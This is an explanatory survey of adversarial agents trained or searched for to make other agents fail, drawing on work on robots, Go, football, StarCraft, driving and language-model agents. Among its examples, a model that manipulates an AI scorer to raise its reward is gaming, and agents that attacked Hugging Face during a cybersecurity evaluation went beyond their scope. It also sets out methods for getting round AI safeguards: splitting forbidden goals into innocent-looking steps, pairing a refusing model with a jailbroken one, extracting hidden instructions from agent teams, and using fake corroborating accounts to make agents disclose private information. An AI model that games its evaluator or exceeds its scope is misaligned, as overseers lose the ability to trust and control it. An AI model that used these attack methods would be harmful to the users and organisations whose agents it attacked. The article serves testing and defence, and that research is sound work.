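# Adversarial agents generated to test or disrupt other agents

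## What an adversarial agent is and what it is used for

An adversarial agent is an AI agent that someone builds, trains or finds by search to make another agent, or a group of agents, fail. A developer can use one to find weaknesses in a driving system or an office assistant before release, and an attacker can use the same agent to exploit them. Some early experiments pitted simulated robots against one another. Many recent ones involve agents built on language models, which read documents, call tools and send each other messages.

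An agent is an AI system that chooses actions over several steps, such as a game player, a driving system or a language model with tools. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action from what it has observed. The target agent is the agent, or group of agents, that the adversarial agent tries to make fail. Some papers call it the "victim". A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in one environment or exchange messages, whether or not they share a goal.

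### Adversarial agents and adversarial inputs

An adversarial agent can affect its target only through what it does or says in the environment they share. An adversarial input is simpler, a single image or prompt that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. The best-known examples are images with pixel changes too small for a person to notice that still make a classifier name the wrong object. Researchers applied the idea to game-playing agents by adding the same kind of noise to what the agents see.

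In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) objected that an attacker can rarely directly edit what a system in use observes. A pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by stepping in front of the car, but cannot make a building vanish from the image. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data, but cannot change a third party's orders.

An adversarial agent can also observe how its target reacts and act again, whereas an altered image acts only once. A language model that refuses a single hostile prompt, the counterpart of an altered image, may still comply over a longer exchange. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing whole sequences of actions, because steps that each look harmless can add up to a harmful result. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, built an automated attacker that splits a forbidden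 goal into innocent-looking requests and adapts them during the conversation. They tried it on 176 harmful scenarios, and Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that some models completed about twice as many harmful tasks as they did under single-prompt tests.

The two ideas overlap, because adversarial agents often win by producing adversarial inputs. In one of the games that Gleave and colleagues used, a simulated humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stands up, but collapses into a contorted pose that disrupts the runner's policy when the runner observes it. The pose is an adversarial input, but the blocker produces it by moving its own joints, without directly altering the runner's sensor data.

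### The general problem

Most methods for generating adversarial agents start from one problem: from a permitted set of policies, find the one that maximises the target's expected loss. In symbols:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,\, \pi_{\text{target}})}\left[ L(\tau) \right]$$

Here π is a candidate policy for the adversary, Π is the set of permitted policies, and τ is one complete encounter with the target. L(τ) is the loss, which is higher the worse the target does. 𝔼 is the average over many encounters, since the two agents and their environment may all behave randomly.

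The target's policy stays fixed during the search. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The assumption also makes the problem easier, because a target that does not learn is effectively part of the environment. This turns a two-player game into a one-player problem that standard training methods can handle. Those methods rarely find the most damaging adversary, so the loss they reach is a lower bound on the worst case.

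The loss defines what counts as failure. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the game's score provides this definition, but in other settings someone has to write it. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aimed to make teams of language-model agents reveal their hidden instructions, and during training it scored each attempt by how closely the answer matched the real text, word by word. Often the loss is 1 if the target agent fails and 0 otherwise, and a judge (a program, a model or a person) decides which. The expected loss is then the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, so the rate is wrong if the judge is wrong.

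The set of behaviours permitted to the adversary determines what counts as realistic, and a careless choice can make the result worthless. If the target is a self-driving car and the adversary may drive without restriction, it can ram the target. Any car would fail that test, so the tester learns nothing about how well this one drives. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving.

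A very narrow set has the opposite fault, because it can leave out more damaging adversaries. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, relying on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a set rate, which varied between runs. At higher rates, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on one task, choosing routes, stayed near 0.85, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. But nobody searched for a more effective liar. A scout that first built up a clean record and lied only when it mattered might do far more damage.

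The last parts of the problem's definition are the attacker's access and budget. Access means what the attacker can see of the target. With black-box access, it sees only behaviour, not code or parameters. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary black-box access with no limit on the number of observations. Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows only the target agent's name or general function, sends queries and reads the final answers. During training, however, they also let the attacker use some internal signals, such as which agent had received a query, so the strict black-box condition applied only during testing. Budget means how many attempts the attacker may make. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for less than 3% of the time steps used to train the targets.

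### Beating a strong target while playing badly

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to solve by hand. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the target plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.25 points a round. Any mixture of the three moves scores a weighted average of these results, so always playing paper is the exact best response to this target.

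An attacker who did not know the target's habits would have to discover them by playing, which is easier with more rounds. Over ten rounds the paper player gains 2.5 points on average, but luck typically shifts the total by about 2.6. Over a hundred rounds the average gain is 25 and luck typically shifts the total by about 8, so the pattern is easy to detect.

Always playing paper is nevertheless a terrible strategy, because an opponent who always plays scissors beats it every round. The target beats that scissors player by 0.25 points a round but loses to the paper player, so the three cannot be ranked from best to worst. The relation between them is non-transitive. The paper player's success reveals a weakness in the target's play but does not measure the paper player's general ability.

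The agents that Gleave and colleagues targeted had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents, and they could beat a range of normal ones. In the runner-and-blocker game, the collapsing adversary still beat the runner 86% of the time, against 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time but did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of those games. Researchers later found a similar pattern in Go, where an adversary that beats a superhuman program loses to amateurs. A good record against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence that a target has no such vulnerability.

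### Testing and disruption

The formula applies regardless of who runs the search or why. Gleave and colleagues present their adversaries both as a threat that practitioners should know about and as a tool for uncovering failures in harmless settings. Material from one use can also serve the other. For example, Jia and colleagues built their test attacker on 600 attack prompts from anonymised company traffic.

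The uses differ in purpose, in permission and in what follows a success. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, within a scope that sets which systems and actions the test may involve. A successful red team reports the weakness so that the developer can repair it or train the target against the adversary, whereas a successful attacker has reason to keep the weakness secret and exploit it again. A permitted test can still cause harm if it goes outside its scope. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

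### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Developers commonly red-team a system before release with a malicious human user in mind as the attacker. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this leaves out attacks by other agents and attacks on the exchanges between agents.

Part of their evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who in 2024 divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker model with fewer constraints. Individual models succeeded in generating vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time when they worked on separate parts of the task. Testing each model separately would have revealed little of this risk. According to Anderson, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 has since divided work in a similar way, having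 Claude break an espionage campaign into benign-looking subtasks and getting other Claude agents to carry them out.

An agent may also behave differently when it faces another agent. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned prompt injection, which is text placed in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, but never did so with a human scorer. The model did not invent the trick, since the documents had described it, but a test with only human scorers would have missed the behaviour.

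On this basis, Hammond and colleagues call for multi-agent adversarial testing to check whether agents can jointly overcome safeguards, whether cooperation continues when one member is malicious, whether agents can extract information from one another, and whether attacks spread from agent to agent.

Later work strengthens the case for testing groups of agents, though some of it involves no adversary. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed their ethical specifications less well. Agents working on a narrow piece of a problem dropped constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds the fair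 caveat that no such study establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

Testing a team of agents with attacks designed for single agents can also make the team look safer than it is. Jia and colleagues found that black-box attacks of this kind work far less well on teams, because a coordinating agent decides which member receives a request and may reword it before passing it on. The attacker they built for teams succeeded in close to 80% of attempts.

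Hammond and colleagues also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, "security testing and evaluations are applied only to individual systems" for state-of-the-art models. They cited several experimental attacks on networks of language-model agents, so the claim is probably about the testing of leading models, not all research.

Taken literally, it no longer holds. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, some running GPT-5-class models, acted for human users. In one attack, a single attacker used three accounts to contact an agent about an invented audit, and each account named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents checked as suggested and then disclosed private information. The attacker exploited the habit of checking a claim with others, which would count as good behavior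 in a single-agent test. Anthropic's experiment with the lying scout is also a modest exception.

The claim is still largely right for the tests that developers publish when they release a model. Developers report these tests in system cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks. In August 2026 Anderson found only two exceptions: some basic multi-agent capability evaluations in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business. Neither is a search for the adversary that does a group the most harm. The summary of agentic safety in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 covers malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection. Commercial concerns may be part of the obstacle. Agents from rival developers will encounter each other in use, so a realistic test would need both companies' systems, and Hammond and colleagues warn that worries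 about commercial secrets could hinder this.

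## Training an opponent against a fixed target

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The method doesn't need a description of how the environment works, only many attempts and a score for each.

Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the environment behaves the same way throughout training. That assumption fails when the opponent is also learning, so an attacker can freeze the target and then train an adversary with the same algorithms used to train simulated robots to walk. Gleave and colleagues call the trained adversary an adversarial policy.

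### How freezing the target removes a player

In a game between two simulated robots, the state *s* includes the position and speed of every joint. At each step the adversary picks an action $a_\alpha$ and the target picks an action $a_\nu$. The simulator's physics then give the probability $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ of each possible next state $s'$. A frozen target draws its action from a policy $\pi_\nu$ that never changes. Averaging over the target's possible actions therefore gives new probabilities that depend only on the state and on the adversary's own action:

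$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

Suppose a blocker can drop to the floor in front of a runner. The runner jumps 30% of the time and gets past on 90% of its jumps. It stumbles the other 70% of the time and gets past on 10% of its stumbles. Dropping to the floor therefore lets the runner past with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Because the runner isn't learning, this probability stays constant, and the blocker can treat it as part of the environment, like the friction of the floor. If the runner were learning too, the probability would rise as its jumping improved, and the blocker's earlier experience would become out of date.

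The attacker gives the adversary a positive reward when the target loses and a negative reward when the target wins, so the adversary collects the most reward by making the target fail.

Black-box access to the target is enough to train an adversary. An attacker who lacks the target's policy cannot compute the sum above, but a reinforcement learner can learn from samples of the next state instead. Each time the adversary moves, the target and the simulator together produce such a sample with the right probabilities.

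Some targets have a memory, as they did in three of the four games below. This complicates the problem because such a target's reply depends on what it has seen earlier, which the adversary cannot determine from the current state. The adversary is still the only player, but it sees only part of the situation.

### Simulated robots that lose to a heap on the floor

The four games came from Bansal and colleagues, who had published them with trained players in 2018. One is a penalty shoot-out between two humanoids, and another is the runner-and-blocker game. The other two are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Each player senses its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

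Bansal's team had trained the players in pairs, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, 1.5% to 2.9% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Gleave's team trained five adversaries per target from different random starting points and kept the best.

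In both the shoot-out and the runner-and-blocker game, the winning adversaries never stood up. The best-known result is the collapsed blocker's 86% win rate, but it was measured against a single runner, the only one available for that game.

The runner had never met an opponent that lay on the floor, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behaviour would have done as well, using one opponent that moved at random and another that went limp. In the shoot-out, these beat the target in as many as 30% to 50% of games, so unfamiliarity alone explains a good part of the losses there. In the other games, they won less than 1% of the time. The runner could evidently cope with odd behaviour and failed only against behaviour that had been trained to defeat it.

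The test that hid the blocker from the runner showed that the damage came through what the runner saw. Recordings of activity inside the targets' networks are consistent with this. The researchers built a statistical model of the activity that a normal opponent produces, and found that the adversary pushed the network further from that pattern than even the random opponent did.

The sumo results were weaker. A sumo player loses as soon as it falls, so the humanoid adversary could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One target fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two targets, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. The ant adversaries did much worse.

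Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has more power when it controls more of what the target observes. A humanoid's joint positions contribute 24 numbers to the target's observations, while an ant's contribute only 15. The comparison supports the idea but doesn't isolate the effect of observations, because a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

Self-play was supposed to prevent such failures by bringing both players to a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. At that point, no new opponent can beat the target more often than the one it trained with. The collapsed blocker did beat it more often, so training had not reached equilibrium, even though it produced players that looked competent against one another.

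Retraining the runner against the adversary that beat it cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Mixing normal and adversarial opponents during retraining reduced this loss, though a normal blocker then won 57% of games, up from just under half before retraining. When the researchers trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had.

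The new adversaries won by lying flat and tripping the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues considered this modest progress, because the retrained runner seems to have become harder to confuse and an attacker had to get in its way instead.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were never very good at their games, so a stronger target might not have had such a weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, score points for the area they control, and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession.

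KataGo chooses moves in two stages. First, a neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. KataGo's strength depends on the number of positions it explores per move, called "visits". Without search, it plays like a weak professional, and the researchers estimate that it is stronger than any human beyond about 128 visits.

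The adversary also searches. At its own turns it explores next the move *c* with the highest score:

$$\bar V(c) + k\,p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions already explored after the move, $p(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to the move, $n(c)$ is the number of positions explored after it, $N$ is the number of all positions explored from the current one, and $k$ controls how much the search explores. The counts leave out most positions where it is the target's turn to move.

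If $k$ = 1 and $N$ = 101, a move with value 0.6, probability 0.5 and 49 explored positions scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/50 = 0.7. A move with value 0.4, probability 0.3 and 5 explored positions scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 10/6 = 0.9, so the search tries the second move next even though its value so far is lower.

The method is close to standard except in how the search handles the opponent's turns. An ordinary search favours the reply that is worst for the searching player, so it soon rates a trap with one good answer as worthless. The adversary's search instead samples the reply from KataGo's own network, so a trap keeps its value as long as KataGo seldom finds the answer, even if another player would find it obvious.

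This requires more than black-box access, because the attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position, though it does not need the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of an open program has it.

The version of the method that needs the least computation models KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, which multiplies the computation by the size of that search. Modeling KataGo without search was good enough for most purposes.

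The adversary trained by playing against a frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Because the adversary began with random parameters, it would have lost almost every game against the finished program and learned very little. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo, moved it to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold, and finally increased the amount of search that KataGo used.

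The first adversary trained this way won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passed, and the adversary passed too. The game was then scored under computer rules, which count the board as it stands, so KataGo got no points for territory that contained the adversary's scattered stones.

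Human players would have agreed to remove those stones before counting, and some observers concluded that KataGo had only followed human etiquette. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off its human-friendly settings and that it lost under rules it had trained on. After its last move in these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won about 1% of them.

The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result. The first adversary lost every game against the patched program, so they repeated the attack. The second adversary did not rely on scoring rules. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

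This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo's play is far above human level. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where one move can take over an hour on good home hardware. In five positions taken from games it had lost, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

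Training the adversary would have taken about 2,223 days, or roughly six years, on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself, which would have taken at least 15,881 days. An earlier version of the adversary, with just over half that training, already won 94% of games against the patched program. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo had, but many of them required a lot of computation because KataGo was searching deeply in each one.

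Even so, the adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public Go server it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Its training rewarded it for steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges, and a human who sees the encirclement forming defends against it. The adversary also planned its moves as though its human opponents were KataGo, which probably weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have changed much, since the adversary does badly even against some other versions of KataGo.

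Other superhuman Go programs shared the weakness, and a human could exploit it too. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. A Go expert on the team then studied the adversary's games, learned its strategy and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on the server, and beat it even after giving it nine free stones at the start.

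An attacker could therefore find a flaw in an open system and exploit it in a closed one where such experiments aren't possible. The flaw has not been easy to remove either. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, programs later trained to resist these attacks lost to new ones.

### Learning a copy of the target

KataGo's attackers could use the target's own network to predict its replies. An attacker with black-box access has to build such a predictor from observed behaviour. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, train an imitator of the target alongside the adversary and give the adversary its predictions. A good imitator can estimate how the target would behave in situations that past encounters never reached. The paper criticises the earlier method because an adversary trained only on those encounters has no information about the target's behaviour in such situations.

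The imitator learns in a contest with a second network, the discriminator, which sees moves from both the real target and the imitator and estimates the probability *D* that a given move is genuine. At each step the imitator receives the reward

$$\log D(s, a_\nu) - r_\alpha(s)$$

The first term is highest when the imitator's move passes for the target's. The second term subtracts whatever the adversary gains in that state, so the imitator also learns to be a slightly tougher opponent than the target. Bui and colleagues added the second term partly because the imitator has very little of the target's behaviour to copy early in training.

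The adversary trains on the imitator's forecasts, and its play determines which of the target's reactions the imitator observes. Bui and colleagues prove that the target's expected reward changes only slightly when the adversary's policy changes slightly. The imitator's task therefore stabilizes as the adversary's policy does.

Bui and colleagues claim that their attack is stronger than earlier methods. In the same four robot games, their adversaries won or drew significantly more often. Their success rates are not directly comparable with those of Gleave and colleagues, because Bui and colleagues count draws as successes, whereas Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries to treat a draw as a loss.

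Imitation also requires many observations. Wang and colleagues considered it for Go and expected it to take more than the tens of millions of timesteps that Bui's team had needed to imitate simulated robots.

### Attacking a team from within or from the sidelines

All the adversaries described so far were the target's declared opponents. Many agents have no opponent, only colleagues or bystanders, and an attacker can try to use either against them.

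In 2023 Li and colleagues introduced adversarial minority influence, an attack on cooperative teams. The attacker controls one member, freezes the others and trains that member to sway them towards behaviour the attacker chooses. The argument about freezing applies here unchanged, because the rest of the team becomes part of the environment.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise two objections to this attack. The first is that an attacker must infiltrate the team or take over a member, which is often impossible. The second is that the work does not separate the influence of a hostile member from the loss of a useful one. In their experiments, making one member act at random severely raised a team's failure rate. The second objection matters more for interpreting results, and it suggests comparing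 the trained saboteur with a control member that acts at random or does nothing, as Gleave and colleagues did with their opponents.

Peng and colleagues' own adversaries are bystanders that share the target's surroundings but take no direct part in its task, such as other cars on a road. Unlike a direct opponent, a bystander cannot read the target's reward and usually sees only part of what is going on.

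To replace the missing reward, the researchers list the ways the target can fail, which they call failure paths. For a car, these include crashing, arriving too late and driving against traffic. The adversary's reward is a weighted sum of its progress along each path, with weights the researchers choose by hand for each task.

Measuring that progress at every step would require a full view of the scene. Peng and colleagues instead train a network *M* with a memory to guess the reward at each step from the adversaries' partial observations $o_t$. At the end of an episode they know only whether the target failed, and this fixes the true total $R$. The network learns by reducing the error

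$$\left(R - \sum_{t} M(o_t)\right)^2$$

Its estimates must therefore add up to the right total, so it assigns more credit to the moments that tend to precede a failure. In a StarCraft battle with eight soldiers a side and two adversaries, training with these estimates took 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million with a conventional reward. On the hardest map, the two approaches reduced the target's win rate about equally.

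The tests used a simplified driving simulator and small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the battles, the target's army fought units controlled by the game's own program. The adversarial units stood outside the fight and could not directly harm the target's army.

| Scenario | Target's win rate without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft: one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
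| StarCraft: one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft: eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft: mixed armies of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Driving: three target cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| Driving: one target car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

These effects are large, but the driving figures deserve some caution. Peng and colleagues report falls of 88 and 44 points in their table and 80% and 40% elsewhere in the same paper. At the intersection, three adversarial cars surrounded a single target and could block it or cause a crash without misleading it. The paper reports no test that hid these cars from the target, so the results do not show how much of the damage came from confusion and how much from obstruction. The StarCraft units were "neutral" only in that they did no direct damage. The target had to win within a time limit, so they could make it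 fail just by delaying it.

As with the robots, retraining against the adversaries worsened ordinary performance. A StarCraft team went from winning no games under attack to winning 80% of them, but its win rate in ordinary battles fell from 95% to 35%.

### What the method requires

The most obvious drawback of this training is the number of encounters it needs with the target. Gleave and colleagues trained for 20 million timesteps, which took hours because a simulator runs fast and in parallel. An agent that needed one second for each action would take about 231 days to complete as many. Wang and colleagues used about a million games of Go. The owner of an online service could notice or limit this much traffic, but an attacker with a private copy of the target faces neither problem.

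The target must also stay unchanged. The first Go adversary lost every game after a single rule change, and as its training against the newest KataGo went on, its win rate against an older version fell to about 22%. An update made for unrelated reasons might therefore make an adversary ineffective. Peng and colleagues argue that attackers of self-driving cars have time to act, because makers need years to retrain and re-test a driving system. The Go expert's victories are another reason not to rely on updates, because a person who understands a flaw can adapt to a new version much faster than an adversary that has only memorised an old one.

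Nearly every experiment here took place in a simulator or a board game, where an adversary can fail millions of times without consequence and restart from the same position. A simulated Go board is equivalent to a real one, but simulated robots and cars differ from physical ones. The collapsed blocker exploited exact readings of its joint positions, which no camera would supply, and Peng's driving simulator has no cameras or other realistic sensors. It is not yet known whether a physical robot would fall for a similar pose.

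Finally, the method needs a clear reward, and few tasks outside games have one. Peng and colleagues had to invent failure paths and weights for driving, and an office assistant that handles thousands of different requests has no single result to train on. If the reward is badly chosen, the adversary learns to cause failures other than the ones the test was meant to find.

Even with a good reward, one training run tends to settle on the first trick that earns it. Wang and colleagues discovered the ring of stones only because they had blocked the passing trick and trained a second attack. Quality-diversity search instead looks for several weaknesses in one run by keeping the best adversary of each of many different kinds.

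## Searching for many different failures and estimating how often they occur

A test of a commercial planner for self-driving trucks shows how repetitive an adversary from a single training run can be. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for collisions in simulations where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random sensor errors.

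The researchers then tried adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find likely sequences of disturbances that end in failure. At every step, their adversary shifted where the truck perceived the other vehicle to be, so it acted through adversarial inputs rather than by driving that vehicle. It received a higher reward for errors that were more probable under a model of sensor noise, and a penalty if the run ended without a collision. The penalty grew with the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the run. After training, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

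Warner and colleagues warn that this method is prone to "mode collapse", in which every failure follows a similar pattern. When they grouped the error sequences statistically, they found only three distinct variants. They compared it with a second method, which trains a generative model to produce whole sequences of errors, retrains it on the 30% that leave the truck least safe, and repeats. The second method caused collisions in only about 3% of 300 runs, but the collisions were more varied.

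The generative model's error sequences were also far more probable, with an average log-probability of about −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Because these are logarithms, the difference in probability is enormous, even allowing for differences in how long the runs lasted. The adversary with the 94.6% success rate probably achieved it by combining errors that are practically impossible under the noise model.

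### A map of weaknesses in a football agent

Quality-diversity search is designed to find varied results. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called MADRID and applies it to TiZero, a set of agents that each control one outfield player in simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and beat earlier football agents by a wide margin.

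MADRID searches for starting positions and takes its opponents from a fixed list of 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's three built-in bots. A scenario consists of the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball, 42 numbers in all, and play runs from there for 128 steps (a full match has 3,000).

The search stores its results in a grid. Samvelyan and colleagues divided the pitch into 160 areas where the ball could be and repeated these areas for each reference policy, which gives 8,160 cells in total. Each cell holds at most one scenario, the worst found so far for TiZero when the ball is in that area and TiZero is compared with that policy.

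"Worst" means the highest regret, the gap between what the best possible policy would achieve in a scenario and what the target achieves there:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta = V_\theta(\pi^{*}, \pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

Here θ is the scenario, $\pi_T$ is the target's policy and $\pi^{*}$ is the best possible one. $V_\theta(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is the average result for A when it plays B from that position, with 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 if nobody scores. Since nobody knows the best policy for football, MADRID uses a reference policy instead. The best policy would do at least as well as the reference, so the true regret is at least as high as the measured regret, apart from chance variation.

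After filling some cells with random scenarios, the search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored scenario and its reference policy.
2. Shift the players and the ball by small random amounts. This is the mutation.
3. Play the new scenario with the reference policy against TiZero and with TiZero against itself, four times over, and average the regret.
4. Find the cell that matches the ball's new position. Store the new scenario there if the cell is empty or if its present occupant has lower regret.

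Suppose the reference policy scores in three of its four games and the other ends without a goal, for a value of 0.75. Playing against itself from the same side of the same position, TiZero scores in one game, concedes in another and finishes two without a goal, for a value of 0. The regret is 0.75, so the new scenario replaces the stored scenario if that has a regret of 0.5, but not if it has a regret of 1.

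The mutation step matters because scenarios that give TiZero slight trouble are good starting points for finding ones that give it serious trouble. On purely random scenarios, TiZero was stronger than all the reference policies, and average regret was slightly below zero. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version that kept the grid but filled it with new random scenarios. It did about as well as the version with mutation at first, then fell behind because it could not build on the scenarios it had already found.

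The full search found high-regret scenarios all over the pitch. The reference policy scored against TiZero in about 70% of them, and in around 90% a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. By watching the worst cases, the researchers identified several distinct mistakes:

- TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside.
- It sometimes shot into its own goal without any pressure from an opponent.
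- Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a slow-moving attacker could walk past three defenders.
- It shot from narrow angles when a small adjustment would have given it a better chance.
- It held on to the ball when a teammate was better placed, a pass that even the easiest built-in bot makes.

Regret has an advantage over counting the goals that TiZero conceded, which would fill the grid with positions where any team would concede. A scenario has high regret only if another policy did better from the same position, so high regret points to a mistake that TiZero could have avoided. This list gives a developer five separate problems to fix, whereas the attack on KataGo revealed one blunder in great depth.

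The map's grid guarantees variety only in the ball's position, and neighbouring cells may well contain the same mistake. Each score comes from four games that involve a good deal of chance, and the search keeps the highest scores, so some stored scenarios probably scored well by luck. Most importantly, the search begins by placing players at random, so it can settle on positions that would never occur in a match. The 90% figure covers only the scenarios that MADRID kept and does not measure how often TiZero goes wrong in ordinary play.

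### Keeping adversaries plausible

Implausible tests are a more serious problem for self-driving cars, because an unrestrained adversary can ram them. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) treats the car under test as one agent and everything around it, such as other cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, as possible adversaries. The tester specifies what the car must do (ψ) and the limits each adversary must respect (φ). The search then looks for adversaries that satisfy φ while the car violates ψ.

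The tester writes both in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. In a test of adaptive cruise control, where the adversary drives the car in front, the specification is

$$\psi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(d \ge 4.7\ \text{m})$$

**G** means "at every moment in the interval", so the distance *d* between the two cars must never fall below 4.7 metres. Qin and colleagues measured *d* from front bumper to front bumper, so 4.7 metres is roughly one car length plus a small margin.

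A formula of this kind also yields a score. If the closest the cars come is 6.2 metres, the target satisfies the specification by 1.5 metres, and if it is 4.2 metres, the target violates the specification by 0.5 metres. The adversary's reward is the negative of this score, so it gets a higher reward for a near miss than for a harmless run, and the tester does not have to design a reward by hand.

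The adversary receives that reward only if it has obeyed all its own limits, which the tester ranks by importance. If it breaks one, it receives a fixed penalty for that limit and for every limit ranked below it. With three limits, the penalty is three units for breaking the most important and one unit for breaking the least important. The adversary therefore cannot gain by breaking a more important limit to keep a less important one.

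Qin and colleagues had to add such a limit to a test in which the adversary merges into the target's lane. The adversary must start the merge from in front of the target. Otherwise it can always cause a crash by driving into the target's side, which would not be evidence of a fault in the target's driving.

With the limit in place, 71% of runs ended in a collision after 106 training episodes, and about 76% after 371. In another test, the adversary approached a yellow light ahead of the target and was told to keep to the speed limit and not run a red light. It learned to lead the target towards the junction and get through on yellow, while the target braked too late and was still in the junction when the light turned red. After 247 episodes, the adversary succeeded in 64% of runs without breaking any rules.

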